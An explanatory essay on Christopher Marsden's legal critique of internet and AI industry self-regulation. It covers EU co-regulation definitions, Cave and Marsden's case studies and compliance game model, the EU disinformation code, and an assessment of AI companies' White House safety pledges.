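# Christopher Marsden's critique of industry self-regulation for platforms and AI companies

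## What Marsden objects to in self-regulation

Self-regulation means that the firms in an industry write and enforce the rules for their own conduct. Much of the internet developed this way. From the mid-1990s, industry bodies rated websites and games, ran hotlines for reports of illegal images, managed domain names and drew up codes of conduct, usually with the goodwill of governments that did not want to slow a new market.

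Christopher Marsden is professor of artificial intelligence, technology and the law at Monash University in Melbourne, and has worked on internet law since 1995, according to his Monash Lens profile. He objects to self-regulation on legal grounds, arguing that self-regulatory bodies exercise power over the public without the mandate, openness or fair procedure that the law requires of a public authority. He accepts industry rule-making only where a statute backs it, and he has since applied the same test to AI companies.

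### The European definitions

Marsden takes his terms from the European Union. The *Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making*, which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed in December 2003, defines self-regulation as the possibility for businesses, employers and unions, non-governmental organisations or associations to adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". These guidelines are typically codes of practice. In co-regulation, the legislature passes an act that sets the objectives, entrusts recognised parties in the field with reaching them, and specifies what happens if those parties fail to comply.

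Self-regulation and co-regulation differ in their legal footing rather than in who does the daily work. A trade association could write the same code under either. If a purely voluntary code fails, the Commission may consider proposing a law, but a law already exists when a co-regulatory code fails. Cave and Marsden (2008), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodies in the Internet*, adopted these definitions and added, from the EU's 2007 directive on audiovisual media, that co-regulation should let the state step in when the arrangement misses its objectives. They call both self- and co-regulatory organisations "XROs".

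The Agreement also limited both mechanisms. The Commission had to ensure that any use of them was transparent, involved representative parties and benefited the public. Neither mechanism was to apply "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". Read literally, this excludes industry codes from most online speech, since taking down a post or blocking a site interferes with freedom of expression. The European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* summarises a committee report by Monica Frassoni, which recommended that Parliament refuse any co-regulation law without provisions for verification and for calling the matter back. The report also reserved the right to go to court over self-regulatory rules that encroached on the legislature.

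A new agreement replaced the 2003 text in 2016. Verbruggen (2017), in *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation*, points out that the new agreement neither defines nor mentions the two terms. The only definitions left are working definitions in a non-binding Commission handbook.

### The legal argument

Marsden argues that private bodies are deciding matters of public policy, such as which websites a household can reach, what age rating a game carries and who may hold a domain name. Cave and Marsden name intellectual property, freedom of expression, crime fighting and privacy as fields with a strong public interest, and conclude that none can be left to self-regulation without repeated impact assessment and review.

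Marsden also objects that industry bodies lack the legal basis of a statutory regulator, which gets its authority from a legislature and must use it in line with administrative law. In *Internet co-regulation and constitutionalism*, Marsden (2012) extends this objection even to co-regulation, writing that hybrid schemes "do not meet the administrative and statute-based legitimacy of regulation", although they plainly carry out public policy. Pure self-regulation gives the state no formal role, so it must fall further short.

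Self-regulation also gives little say to outsiders, who generally include users. The industry decides whom the rules bind and who has a voice, whereas under statutory regulation this depends on jurisdiction. Cave and Marsden observe that a self-regulatory body, left to itself, tends to develop in line with its participants' interests, although they allow for some altruism.

Human rights law primarily binds public authorities, so a person who takes a private body to court must show that it was performing a public function. The English cases Marsden cites reached different results. In *Poplar Housing v Donoghue* (2001), the Court of Appeal treated a housing association as performing the local council's own function, which opened it to review. In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), a majority of the House of Lords held that a private care home was not performing a public function, even though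 the council had placed the resident there under a contract. A website owner with a complaint against an industry body that has no contract with the state may well be in a weaker position than that resident.

Users therefore live under rules they had no part in making and face decisions they often cannot inspect or appeal. The three parts of Marsden's complaint need different remedies.

A rule-maker's legitimacy is the basis on which people can accept its authority, such as a democratic mandate, representation or accountability. In *Internet Co-Regulation*, Marsden discusses YouTube's practice of removing videos because somebody objects to them. A person who uploads a video has accepted the terms of use, but YouTube wrote those terms and can rewrite them, and nobody represented users when it wrote them. Marsden (2011), in *Internet co-regulation as part of the broader regulatory debate*,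 lists among the forms of online regulation "contractual rules imposed by the dominant service provider on its customers". Consent to such rules means less when the provider is so dominant that everyone the customer knows uses it.

Transparency concerns whether people can see the rules and how the rule-maker applies them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplies internet providers with a confidential list of addresses to block. In December 2008 it added a Wikipedia page that showed the cover of *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, with a photograph of a naked girl. Several large providers blocked the page, and many readers saw only an ordinary error message. The foundation reversed its decision within days. Wikipedia's many readers and editors worked out what had happened, but the owner of a small site might never have learned why visitors had stopped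 coming.

Due process means notice, reasons, a hearing and an appeal for the person affected. Cave and Marsden note that expulsion from a social network or virtual world can be a heavy penalty, because people build up a reputation and friendships there. If the operator of Second Life, a virtual world with its own currency, closes a trader's account overnight, the company that wrote the rule, investigated the breach and imposed the penalty also handles any complaint. Open Rights Group's *ORG Regulation Report II* (2020) found that internet content regulation still lacked accountable, balanced and independent procedures.

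A firm can fix one of these defects without fixing the others. For example, it may publish all its rules but offer no appeal, or run a careful appeal system for rules that no outsider helped write.

Marsden's objections rest on statutes, judgments and the constitutions of private bodies. These sources can establish a gap in accountability, where a person whose site is blocked has no right to reasons and perhaps no court to go to. They don't show how often sites are wrongly blocked, or whether a public regulator would have made fewer mistakes. For evidence of how self-regulation works in practice, Marsden relies on 21 case studies of internet bodies, though a reviewer writing from an Australian perspective found that his book could have explained its measures of success more clearly.

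### Twelve degrees of state involvement

The 2003 definitions, which Verbruggen calls a straitjacket, suggest a clean choice between industry and law. He gives advertising as an example that fits neither definition. In the early 1990s the Commission pressed advertisers to coordinate their national codes or face legislation. The advertisers founded the European Advertising Standards Alliance in 1992, and the Commission went on backing it informally for years. The industry was hardly acting "for itself" under that pressure, but no law had entrusted the alliance with any task.

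Marsden had met the same difficulty. With the economist Jonathan Cave he drew up a scale from 0 to 11, named after the Beaufort scale for wind, which ranks schemes by how far government takes part. These are its main steps, from Cave and Marsden:

| Level | Type of scheme | Part played by government |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Pure" unenforced self-regulation | Informal contact only |
| 3 | Standardised self-regulation | Formally approves the standards |
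| 4 | Discussed self-regulation | Discusses principles beforehand, but approves and audits nothing |
| 5 | Recognised self-regulation | Recognises the body, which has an informal policy role |
| 7 | Sanctioned self-regulation | Recognises the body, which has a formal policy role |
| 8 | Approved self-regulation | Discusses principles less formally, then gives approval |
| 9 | Approved compulsory co-regulation | Discusses principles, gives approval and audits the process |
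| 10 | Scrutinised co-regulation | As level 9, with yearly approval of budget and process |
| 11 | Independent body with a stakeholder forum | Imposes the scheme and backs it with a compulsory levy |

Only levels 9 to 11 count as co-regulation, because only schemes at those levels get their force from legislation. PEGI, which puts age ratings on video games across Europe, is at level 7, although it insisted that its founding had been "co-regulatory". The Dutch body NICAM, which classifies films and television, is at level 10, and ICSTIS, then the British regulator of premium-rate telephone services, is at level 11. Government funding is a poor guide to a scheme's level, since Cave and Marsden found no consistent link between public funding and involvement in policy.

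Both ends of the scale are rare in practice. At almost every level, some official has talked to the body, recognised it or approved its work, and up to and including level 8 this happens without a statute. The scale's most important result for Marsden's argument is probably that self-regulation without the state, as textbooks describe it, hardly exists, and that there is a good deal of public influence for which no public authority has to answer.

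Bodies also change level over time. The Association for Television On Demand, a British scheme for video services, was at level 1 in 2008, but the 2011 book placed it at level 10, alongside NICAM. Marsden wrote that "the direction of travel is in almost all cases towards co-regulation".

### A route back for the state

Marsden's 2011 book examines whether internet regulation is a model of "constitutionally responsive co-regulation", a phrase he sets out at the start of *States, firms and legitimacy of regulation* (Marsden 2011). He uses "constitutional" to mean both ordinary administrative justice (fair hearings, a regulator independent of the firms it regulates, participation and openness) and respect for the rights at risk online, chiefly privacy and free expression.

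Many industry bodies did badly as regulators, and Marsden calls the worst of them Potemkin regulators, after the sham villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They look like regulators but lack the money or powers to regulate. He considers them dangerous because they take on a role that government has abandoned and do it poorly.

Marsden (2011) would keep industry rule-making but move it into co-regulation, which he says gives the state "a route back into questions of legitimacy, governance and human rights". A legislature has to pass an act to set up a co-regulatory scheme, so elected members must debate what the scheme is for. The act names the body and its task, so people know whom to hold responsible. Courts can review the scheme's decisions once public power visibly lies behind them. The firms keep the technical work, which they usually understand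 better than officials do.

In reviews that the publisher quotes to promote Marsden's book, Martina Gillen called it a "pragmatic and reasoned solution" in a debate that had too often offered only state control or self-management, and the *Cambridge Law Journal* found it "evidence-based and cutting-edge". A reviewer with an Australian perspective was less enthusiastic. Australia had used co-regulation in broadcasting and telecommunications since the late 1980s, and the reviewer thought this experience gave less reason for optimism than Marsden seemed to feel.

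In 2012 Marsden welcomed a "long overdue emphasis" on human rights in recent European judgments about co-regulation. He argued that internet regulation is unsustainable unless it protects fundamental rights as well as responding to the market. His leading example is *Scarlet Extended v SABAM*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in November 2011. A Belgian music-rights society had asked for an order requiring an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated files. The Court ruled out such an order, partly because, in the passage Marsden quotes, the filter might not distinguish lawful from unlawful material and "could lead to the blocking of lawful communications". Three months later, in *SABAM v Netlog*, the Court applied the same reasoning to a social network.

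Marsden looked to Europe because British judges were still more reluctant to intervene. As a sign of this, he cites the 2011 challenge by the internet providers BT and TalkTalk to the Digital Economy Act, which enlisted internet companies to fight copyright infringement. The providers largely lost.

The limited scope of the *Scarlet* judgment helps Marsden's case. The Court was reviewing an order that a national court would impose. If the provider had installed the same filter voluntarily, under an industry code, there would have been no order to strike down. Customers would have lost access to the same lawful files and had a much harder time challenging the filter in court.

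### Can the state be trusted with speech?

Many defenders of free expression would rather keep the state out. A government with a formal role in setting the rules for online speech can bend them to its own purposes, and a private body is convenient for this because the minister can say that the industry decided. Cave and Marsden themselves describe how, in 2008, British ministers expected internet providers to help enforce copyright "voluntarily" and proposed statutory penalties in case they did not.

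EDRi, an association of digital-rights groups in Brussels, made this argument against the Commission in its briefing on the agreement that replaced the 2003 text. The Commission acknowledges in its own handbook that pure self-regulation is uncommon and that it generally instigates or facilitates voluntary agreements. Because companies do not owe the public the human rights duties that states owe, officials can bring about restrictions that would have had to comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights if the officials had imposed them directly. The 2003 text barred such schemes where fundamental rights were at stake, but EDRi says the institutions wilfully ignored that rule before dropping it.

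Marsden answers that the state is already involved. The schemes in the middle of his scale are ones that officials have encouraged, recognised or approved, and keeping them informal only makes that official influence hard to see and harder to challenge. If government is going to pressure firms, it would do better to use an act that Parliament has debated and that judges can test against the Charter. EDRi's complaint fits this answer rather well, because it describes government pressure applied without legislation.

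The answer depends on the quality of the law and of the courts. The Digital Economy Act was a statute, but the index to *Internet Co-Regulation* has entries for its "rushed passage through Parliament" and its "impracticality". The High Court still upheld most of it. Where judges defer to ministers on questions of speech, a statute may only formalise government pressure.

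## What case studies of internet bodies and platform codes found

Cave and Marsden published their 21 case studies in 2008 to help the European Commission judge when it could rely on industry bodies. Some of the organisations dealt with content, such as the Internet Watch Foundation and the games-rating scheme PEGI. Others dealt with the internet's technical workings, including ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes standards. A few were single companies or projects, including the social network Bebo and Creative Commons, which issues free copyright licences.

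The researchers interviewed founders and insiders, attended public meetings and sent out a questionnaire. Many of the bodies had unchecked founding "myths", so the researchers concentrated on reforms under way between June and September 2007, which gave them a way to judge the original design. The questionnaire was less useful. Of 19 people who answered questions about the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, only two estimated its annual budget, one at $200,000 and the other at $5 million.

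### Money and boards

Most of the bodies were short of money, and several had minimal staff. Three kinds of body were exceptions. Some provided a service that a market needed, such as Nominet, which runs the registry for the .uk domain names used by British websites. Others had legal backing when they asked industry for money, such as the Dutch film classifier NICAM and KJM, the German authority for protecting young people from harmful media. The third kind charged by volume in a growing market, as PEGI did by charging for each game it rated. A body's age had no significant effect on its budget.

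A body's small budget can understate the resources behind its work, because members often did the work themselves. BT ran its own blocking system, Cleanfeed, and AOL staffed its own hotlines. Cave and Marsden left open whether low budgets reflected efficiency, a real shortage, or costs that members paid directly.

The companies that funded these bodies could also slow change. The Internet Watch Foundation's funding council could veto reform, and Nominet had to poll its whole membership before changing its original mission. PEGI explicitly rejected a formal role for players because it assumed that its member companies already took players' views into account. By contrast, people from outside the industry held most of the board seats at ICSTIS, the premium-rate telephone regulator, and at its sister body for mobile content.

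Cave and Marsden found that neither an advisory board nor a separate funding council was necessary or sufficient for good governance. Standards bodies had used contradictory structures, and the researchers did not conclude that every body should copy ICSTIS. One person might be an academic, a company adviser and a campaigner at once, so counting the outsiders on a board did not reveal much. This complicates Marsden's complaint about representation, because giving users a few seats may not change who makes the decisions.

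Enforcement was weak in several cases. An industry body can usually censure or expel a member, and Cave and Marsden asked whether each body had ever "shown its teeth" by doing so. The video-on-demand association ATVOD was new and had little or no record of punishing members. ICANN had done little against rogue firms among the registrars, which sell domain names. Most people still expected to report harmful content to the police, a government regulator or their internet provider, and had barely heard of the industry bodies.

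Marsden calls hollow regulators "Potemkin" bodies. They can arise when members lose interest, or when an industry sets up a scheme mainly to head off legislation. Cave and Marsden's examples were trustmarks, which are seals of good conduct for online businesses, and the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), whose labels let parents filter websites. These schemes kept innovating, but few firms adopted them and the public hardly knew of them.

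### Why firms keep or break the rules

Most industry bodies have no legal power to make members comply. To explain why some members comply anyway, Cave and Marsden adapted a simple game-theory model from 2004 work by Ashby and colleagues. In the model, the government first decides whether to tolerate some rule-breaking or to step in unless everyone complies. Two firms then independently choose whether to comply. The payoffs represent profits, and Cave and Marsden chose the numbers to illustrate the incentives.

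In the Prisoners' Dilemma, the government is tolerant. If both firms comply, each earns 1, because the industry's good reputation is worth more than the cost of following the rules. If only one complies, it bears the cost and earns −1, while the defector gets the benefits without the cost and earns 2. If both defect, each earns 0.

If a firm expects its rival to comply, it can earn 1 by complying or 2 by defecting. If it expects its rival to defect, it can earn −1 by complying or 0 by defecting. Defecting earns more in both cases, so both firms defect and earn 0, although each would have earned 1 if both had complied.

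Members therefore have a reason to give their own body stronger powers. With these numbers, any penalty above 1 for defecting would make compliance the better choice whatever the rival did, and would leave both firms better off.

Now suppose compliance costs so much that both firms lose by it. If both comply, each earns −1. If only one complies, it earns −2 and the defector earns 1. If both defect, each earns 0. Firms defect here too, but they prefer that outcome to mutual compliance, so they have no wish to fix the problem and the industry body stays ineffective. A penalty above 2 would force them to comply, but would leave both worse off than having no rules. An outsider who sees only widespread rule-breaking could easily mistake this case for the Prisoners' Dilemma and wait for the industry to reform itself.

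The full model has five cases:

| Government and industry | Both comply | One complies (complier, defector) | Both defect | Expected result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict government, low compliance costs | 1, 1 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | Full compliance | Advertising standards |
| Strict government, high compliance costs | −1, −1 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 | Government has to regulate | None given |
| Tolerant government, strong reward for the firm that leads | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | Partial compliance | Internet providers' content rules |
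| Tolerant government, Prisoners' Dilemma | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 0 | Very low compliance, but the body seeks more power | None given |
| Tolerant government, costs above benefits | −1, −1 | −2, 1 | 0, 0 | Hollow body | Trustmarks, ICRA |

The first row differs from the Prisoners' Dilemma only in that a firm that defects alone earns 0 instead of 2, because its defection prompts the government to intervene. A firm that expects its rival to comply now does better by complying too. Mutual defection is still stable, since a firm that expects its rival to defect still prefers 0 to −1. A threat of legislation therefore makes compliance possible but doesn't guarantee it. Where the rules cost firms more than they gain, the government has to regulate directly. This is probably the best theoretical support for Marsden's view that industry rules need legal backing.

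Cave and Marsden also drew on a related model in which the industry body sets its own enforcement policy. A body that maximises its members' joint profit investigates too rarely, even if its penalties look adequate on paper. If the government monitors the body and threatens to step in, the body tightens enforcement just enough to avoid intervention. This threat can fail if the industry has captured the government regulator.

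The games include only two firms, fewer than real industries have, and leave out the public's gains and losses. Cave and Marsden also did not measure the payoffs of the bodies they gave as examples. ICRA's low take-up fits the hollow case, but a Prisoners' Dilemma would have produced much the same result.

### What industry bodies do well

The 2008 study lists more advantages than drawbacks, but warns that the drawbacks may be just as serious. It repeatedly mentions expertise, because people inside an industry often know more about its technology than officials do and can write rules that fit it better. An industry body can also usually change a code faster than a legislature can change a statute, and may settle complaints faster. These advantages matter most where technology changes quickly.

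Firms may face simpler procedures, and the state may save money, though part of that saving can be a cost shifted to industry. Firms that helped write a rule may also feel ownership of it and be more willing to follow it. An industry that cares about its shared reputation has a further reason to police its members, and the industry body can experiment with rewards and sanctions that a public regulator could not easily use.

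Some of the cases support this. W3C and the IETF won wide adoption for their standards and respect for their technical skill. Mobile operators and video-on-demand companies set up schemes without a law forcing them to. PEGI and INHOPE, a network of hotlines for illegal content, showed that limited common standards could work across borders. But much of the list comes from general writing on regulation, and Cave and Marsden did not test whether a statutory body would have done the same work more slowly or at greater cost.

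Cave and Marsden concluded that internet regulation has no "magic bullet". Governments have to make continual political judgments about how to weigh innovation and competitiveness against public safety. Industry rules may suit a technical field with many small firms, while breaches that could cause serious harm may need criminal penalties, which only legislation can provide. They wanted the Commission to assess industry schemes before relying on them, much as it assesses proposed laws. They were more open to self-regulation than Marsden's constitutional argument alone would suggest.

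The sample consisted mostly of examples of best practice. Nearly all the European bodies had their headquarters in Brussels, Geneva or one of five large economies, not including Italy, and the companies were successful. Cave and Marsden point out that Bebo had unusually high standards because it served a vulnerable group of users, and that a site which profits from showing offensive material has no reason to join a body that restricts it. This bias makes the good results harder to generalise, though it arguably makes the bad ones more convincing, since obscure bodies are unlikely to have had more money than well-known ones.

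The study also describes conditions in 2007, when Facebook and YouTube were much smaller than they are now. Most of the bodies it covered coordinated many firms, whereas a large platform today can set the rules for users across a whole continent without consulting a competitor.

### Platforms as their own regulators

In *Platform values and democratic elections* (2020), Marsden, the media scholar Trisha Meyer and the computer scientist Ian Brown asked how governments can regulate social media companies that themselves regulate disinformation. The paper defines disinformation as the motivated faking of news. By March 2019 there were more than 40 national laws against it, although the evidence of harm was thin. Marsden and his co-authors favour co-regulation over leaving the job to governments or companies alone.

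In *Regulating disinformation with artificial intelligence*, an earlier report for the European Parliament, Marsden and Meyer (2019) explain that companies train software to recognise suspicious text, images and accounts. The platform can then remove an item, block it or show it to fewer people, sometimes before any human has looked at it. Platforms handle too much material to moderate it by hand.

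Facebook said at the time that software, rather than users, had detected 99.5 percent of the terrorism-related material it removed, 98.5 percent of the fake accounts and 38 percent of the hate speech. Marsden and Meyer note that nobody outside the company had audited these claims. The percentages also show only how much of the removed material software found before users did, not how much of it was lawful or how much harmful material the software missed.

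Disinformation is harder to recognise than spam because a post's meaning can depend on culture and context. For example, a joke about a hoax may repeat most of the hoax. Marsden and Meyer cite research from 2018 in which automated fact verification was right only 76 percent of the time. That figure is now out of date, but even much better software would not remove the concern about free expression, because people whose lawful posts are removed would still need an explanation and a way to appeal.

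Under human rights law, a restriction on speech must have a basis in law, be necessary, and be the least restrictive way to achieve a legitimate aim. Much disinformation is legal, yet a platform can remove it under its own terms without meeting any of these tests. Marsden and Meyer therefore advised against laws that would push companies to automate more without strong human review and appeals.

Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. After the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook users' data, Facebook cut off much of the access that independent researchers had relied on. About 30 approved academics could still use its data interface to study disinformation. The lack of access weakens claims that the platforms' methods worked, and it limits how firmly Marsden and Meyer could say those methods failed.

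### The EU disinformation code as a test

In 2022 Marsden forecast that codes of conduct would become the preferred way to enforce platform law, through both competition law and co-regulation. He also expected some direct enforcement, notably against app stores. He used disinformation as his case study, at a time when the EU was about to agree the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms.

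Platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and civil society groups agreed on the disinformation code in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022, according to the Transparency Centre's *The Code*, on the signatories' own website. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) counts 43 commitments, which include cutting off advertising money for disinformation, labelling political advertising and helping researchers. In February 2025, the European Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July.

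*Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, describes what this changed. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services. Taking part in a code is one way to do so, though signing does not prove compliance with the Act. A platform that signs must pay for a yearly independent audit of its commitments and has one month to act on the auditor's recommendations. A platform that doesn't sign must show that it deals with the risks by other means, or it could face an investigation and fines.

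Marsden was right about the form regulation would take. A voluntary code now serves as a benchmark for a binding legal duty, and the EU has brought its code on illegal hate speech into the Digital Services Act in the same way. But the legal backing has gaps. Any signatory can withdraw, and if signatories systematically break a code, the Act lets the Commission "invite" them to take action. The Commission's power to fine comes from the duties in the Act itself.

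Platforms used this freedom before the new status took effect. X, then called Twitter, left in May 2023, and the Daily Tribune (2025) reported that it was still absent when the Commission announced the strengthened code. In early 2025 the remaining platforms cut their commitments by 31 percent, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. They made major cuts to their commitments on fact-checking, political advertising transparency and support for researchers. Microsoft dropped all the fact-checking measures, arguing that they were disproportionate.

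The European Digital Media Observatory's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) assessed seven services run by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok for the first half of 2024. Pulse-Z's *From Promises to PR* reports that only Google earned a "high" rating for supporting fact-checkers, while the others got "low" or "partial". But in June 2025 Google announced that it would drop fact-check snippets from its search results, according to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *Report September 2025* (2025).

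The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) complained in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years and were now abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories. Fact-checkers have an interest in platforms committing to use them, but the platforms' formal withdrawals are documented, and the network still considers the code itself fit for purpose.

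A company that stays on the list but drops costly promises resembles the defector in the Prisoners' Dilemma, because it benefits from a reputation that others work to maintain. The approaching audits may have made empty promises riskier. Politics may also have contributed, since the new US administration had attacked the EU's content rules just days before the February announcement. The timing fits both explanations. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* described the same companies' support for moving the hate speech code into the Act as paradoxical. Their support is less puzzling if they were trying to limit costs, because platforms already have legal duties over illegal content, while fact-checking lawful posts is extra work.

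Evidence from the audited period is still limited. The platforms' reports for July to December 2025 were the first to cover a full cycle under the Act, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026), and the companies write these reports themselves. Interface found no standard method for auditing a code and warned that the codes could become performative without stronger monitoring. The Commission must also enforce the Act while helping to broker the codes. EU DisinfoLab's newsletter *Disinfo Update* (November 2026) described the Commission's enforcement as understaffed.

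Civil society groups have meanwhile continued to join the code. QuotaClimat, a French association that works on climate information, joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). New members like this can add scrutiny and expertise, but they cannot replace a commitment that a platform has withdrawn.

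Fuller compliance would not settle the free-speech objection either. Galantino (2023) argued that the Act fails to protect European standards of free expression when public bodies press companies to act against lawful disinformation. The companies' partnerships with fact-checkers remain opaque, and so, to a degree, do the Act's new ways for users to seek redress. A platform could therefore comply fully with the code and still leave a user unable to find out why a lawful post was removed.

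## The comparison between 1990s internet self-regulation and AI companies' voluntary commitments

Marsden extended his criticism to AI companies in a September 2023 talk called "Global AI Self-Regulation", two months after seven of them made safety pledges to the White House. He argued that the industry was repeating the 1990s, when internet companies promised to govern themselves and governments held back.

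The source is a polemical slide deck in which Marsden asserts the parallel more than he demonstrates it. His other comments on AI companies' promises are also brief, mostly slides and remarks to the press, whereas he bases his claims about internet bodies on long empirical reports.

The talk draws four parallels between the two periods. Many of the same companies are making the same claims. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched in 2016, plays the role that the Global Information Infrastructure Commission, a group of business executives formed in 1995, played earlier. Academics and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, lend the effort credibility. Voluntary pledges again precede legislation.

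The first parallel is about half right. Of the sixteen companies that eventually signed the White House pledges, eight were in business before 2000, including Microsoft, IBM, Apple and Amazon, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not. The Partnership on AI is also broader than the 1995 commission because academics and campaigners sit on its board, though they may have little influence. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes.

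### The internet settlement

The Clinton administration set out the American position in its 1997 principles for electronic commerce. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the first principle was that "the private sector should lead". Governments were to encourage self-regulation even where firms needed to act collectively.

Europe reached a similar position through legislation. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that hosts other people's material is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. The directive bars governments from making such companies monitor everything they carry, and requires governments to encourage trade associations to write codes of conduct. Internet firms therefore got legal protection first and wrote most of the detailed rules themselves.

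*The Regulated End of Internet Law* (2020) gives a more complicated history of the period than Marsden's talk. In it, he calls it a myth that the United States simply chose a hands-off approach. In August 1995 a bill that he says was designed partly to mandate filters against pornography passed by 420 votes to 4, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down part of the resulting law. In his account, the unfiltered American internet "arrived by accident". He also warns that changing the settled rules on liability, privacy and encryption on a whim could be catastrophic, so he does not regard the whole settlement as a mistake.

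The clearest failure among his examples is Safe Harbor, a scheme for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. EU law allowed such transfers only to countries with adequate data protection, and the United States had no general privacy law. In 2000 the European Commission accepted a compromise in which American companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles and mostly certified their own compliance. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue companies that broke the promise. After Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by US intelligence in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers. The EU's Court of Justice struck the scheme down in October 2015, in the case known as *Schrems I*.

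The Court's reasoning supports Marsden's critique less than the result does. The judges held that self-certification was not unlawful in itself, although its reliability depended on effective ways to detect and punish violations. The main faults lay with governments, so the scheme would have failed even if every company had complied fully. The principles did not bind American public authorities, national security overrode them, and Europeans had no judicial remedy.

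The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor's replacement, Privacy Shield, on similar grounds in *Schrems II* in July 2020. The Commission approved a third scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it, lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and appealed. American companies still certify themselves under the new framework. The biggest change is in the surrounding public law, which now includes an American review court for complaints about surveillance. That history supports giving industry promises legal backing more than it supports abolishing them.

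### What the AI companies promised

Seven companies signed the White House pledges in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe eight commitments. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders
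- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail
- research risks to society
- put AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change

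The document set no penalties and created no way to monitor progress. Some of its promises were so general that a company could hardly break them, such as the promise to commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July version also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies did present the pledges as a stopgap, saying they would keep to them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

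The G7 governments published their code of conduct for advanced AI in October 2023, a month after Marsden's talk. Its 11 commitments cover matters such as risk management, data protection and transparency reports. Companies had signed the White House document, but they did not sign the G7 code. In 2025 the OECD began collecting companies' own accounts of how they apply the code. This is close to the role Marsden had given the OECD, but participation is also voluntary.

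### What the 1990s can teach

Other writers draw different lessons from the 1990s. The law professor Eric Goldman believes that light regulation let the internet flourish, and in *Generative AI Is Doomed* (2024) he predicts that the push for strong rules will stifle generative AI. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws instead on the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which tried to open monopolised markets to competition. The paper concludes that oversight should focus on how the technology's owners behave, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define.

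Goldman judges self-regulation by new services and economic growth, while Marsden judges it by unaccountable decisions and weak enforcement, so both can be right about the 1990s. Evidence from the period cannot show what would have happened under stricter rules, because no comparable internet developed under them.

The history of 1990s internet self-regulation still undermines any claim that AI is too new for precedents to matter. It also suggests specific things to look for, such as promises without monitoring or an industry forum that never disciplines a member. Only evidence about AI companies can show whether those things are present.

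Much of the 1990s debate concerned companies that carried other people's words, and the argument for leniency was that a host could not check everything its users posted. That argument applies less well to an AI company, which trains and sells its own model, so the comparison arguably understates Marsden's case on this point.

### Did the companies keep their word?

In November 2024, Miller (2024) reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that US AI companies said they were working to fulfil the White House pledges, while former employees and board members were warning lawmakers.

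Wang and other university researchers made the first comprehensive check. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the pledges. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator where the evidence was sufficient. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

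The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13.

The companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or helped sales. All 16 reported on their models' capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, and only those two showed they had tested for all the listed types of risk. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outside reports of vulnerabilities.

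The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company met all three indicators, and even if the other five had each met two, the average would be only 20.8 percent.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require publication and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Scores can also be too high. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that worked against the commitment, and companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed most of the indicators on labelling such content.

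The scores do not show whether the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its business practices already matched the promises well. If so, the White House may have partly written down what the leading companies were doing anyway. They also say there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches to AI work better.

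The results on transparency clearly support Marsden. More than a year after most of the companies had signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what they had promised. The paper recommends precise commitments suited to each type of company, and public reports on how each company has met them. None of this would require legislation, and Marsden would presumably still ask who could penalise a company that published nothing.

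### Voluntary commitments in late 2026

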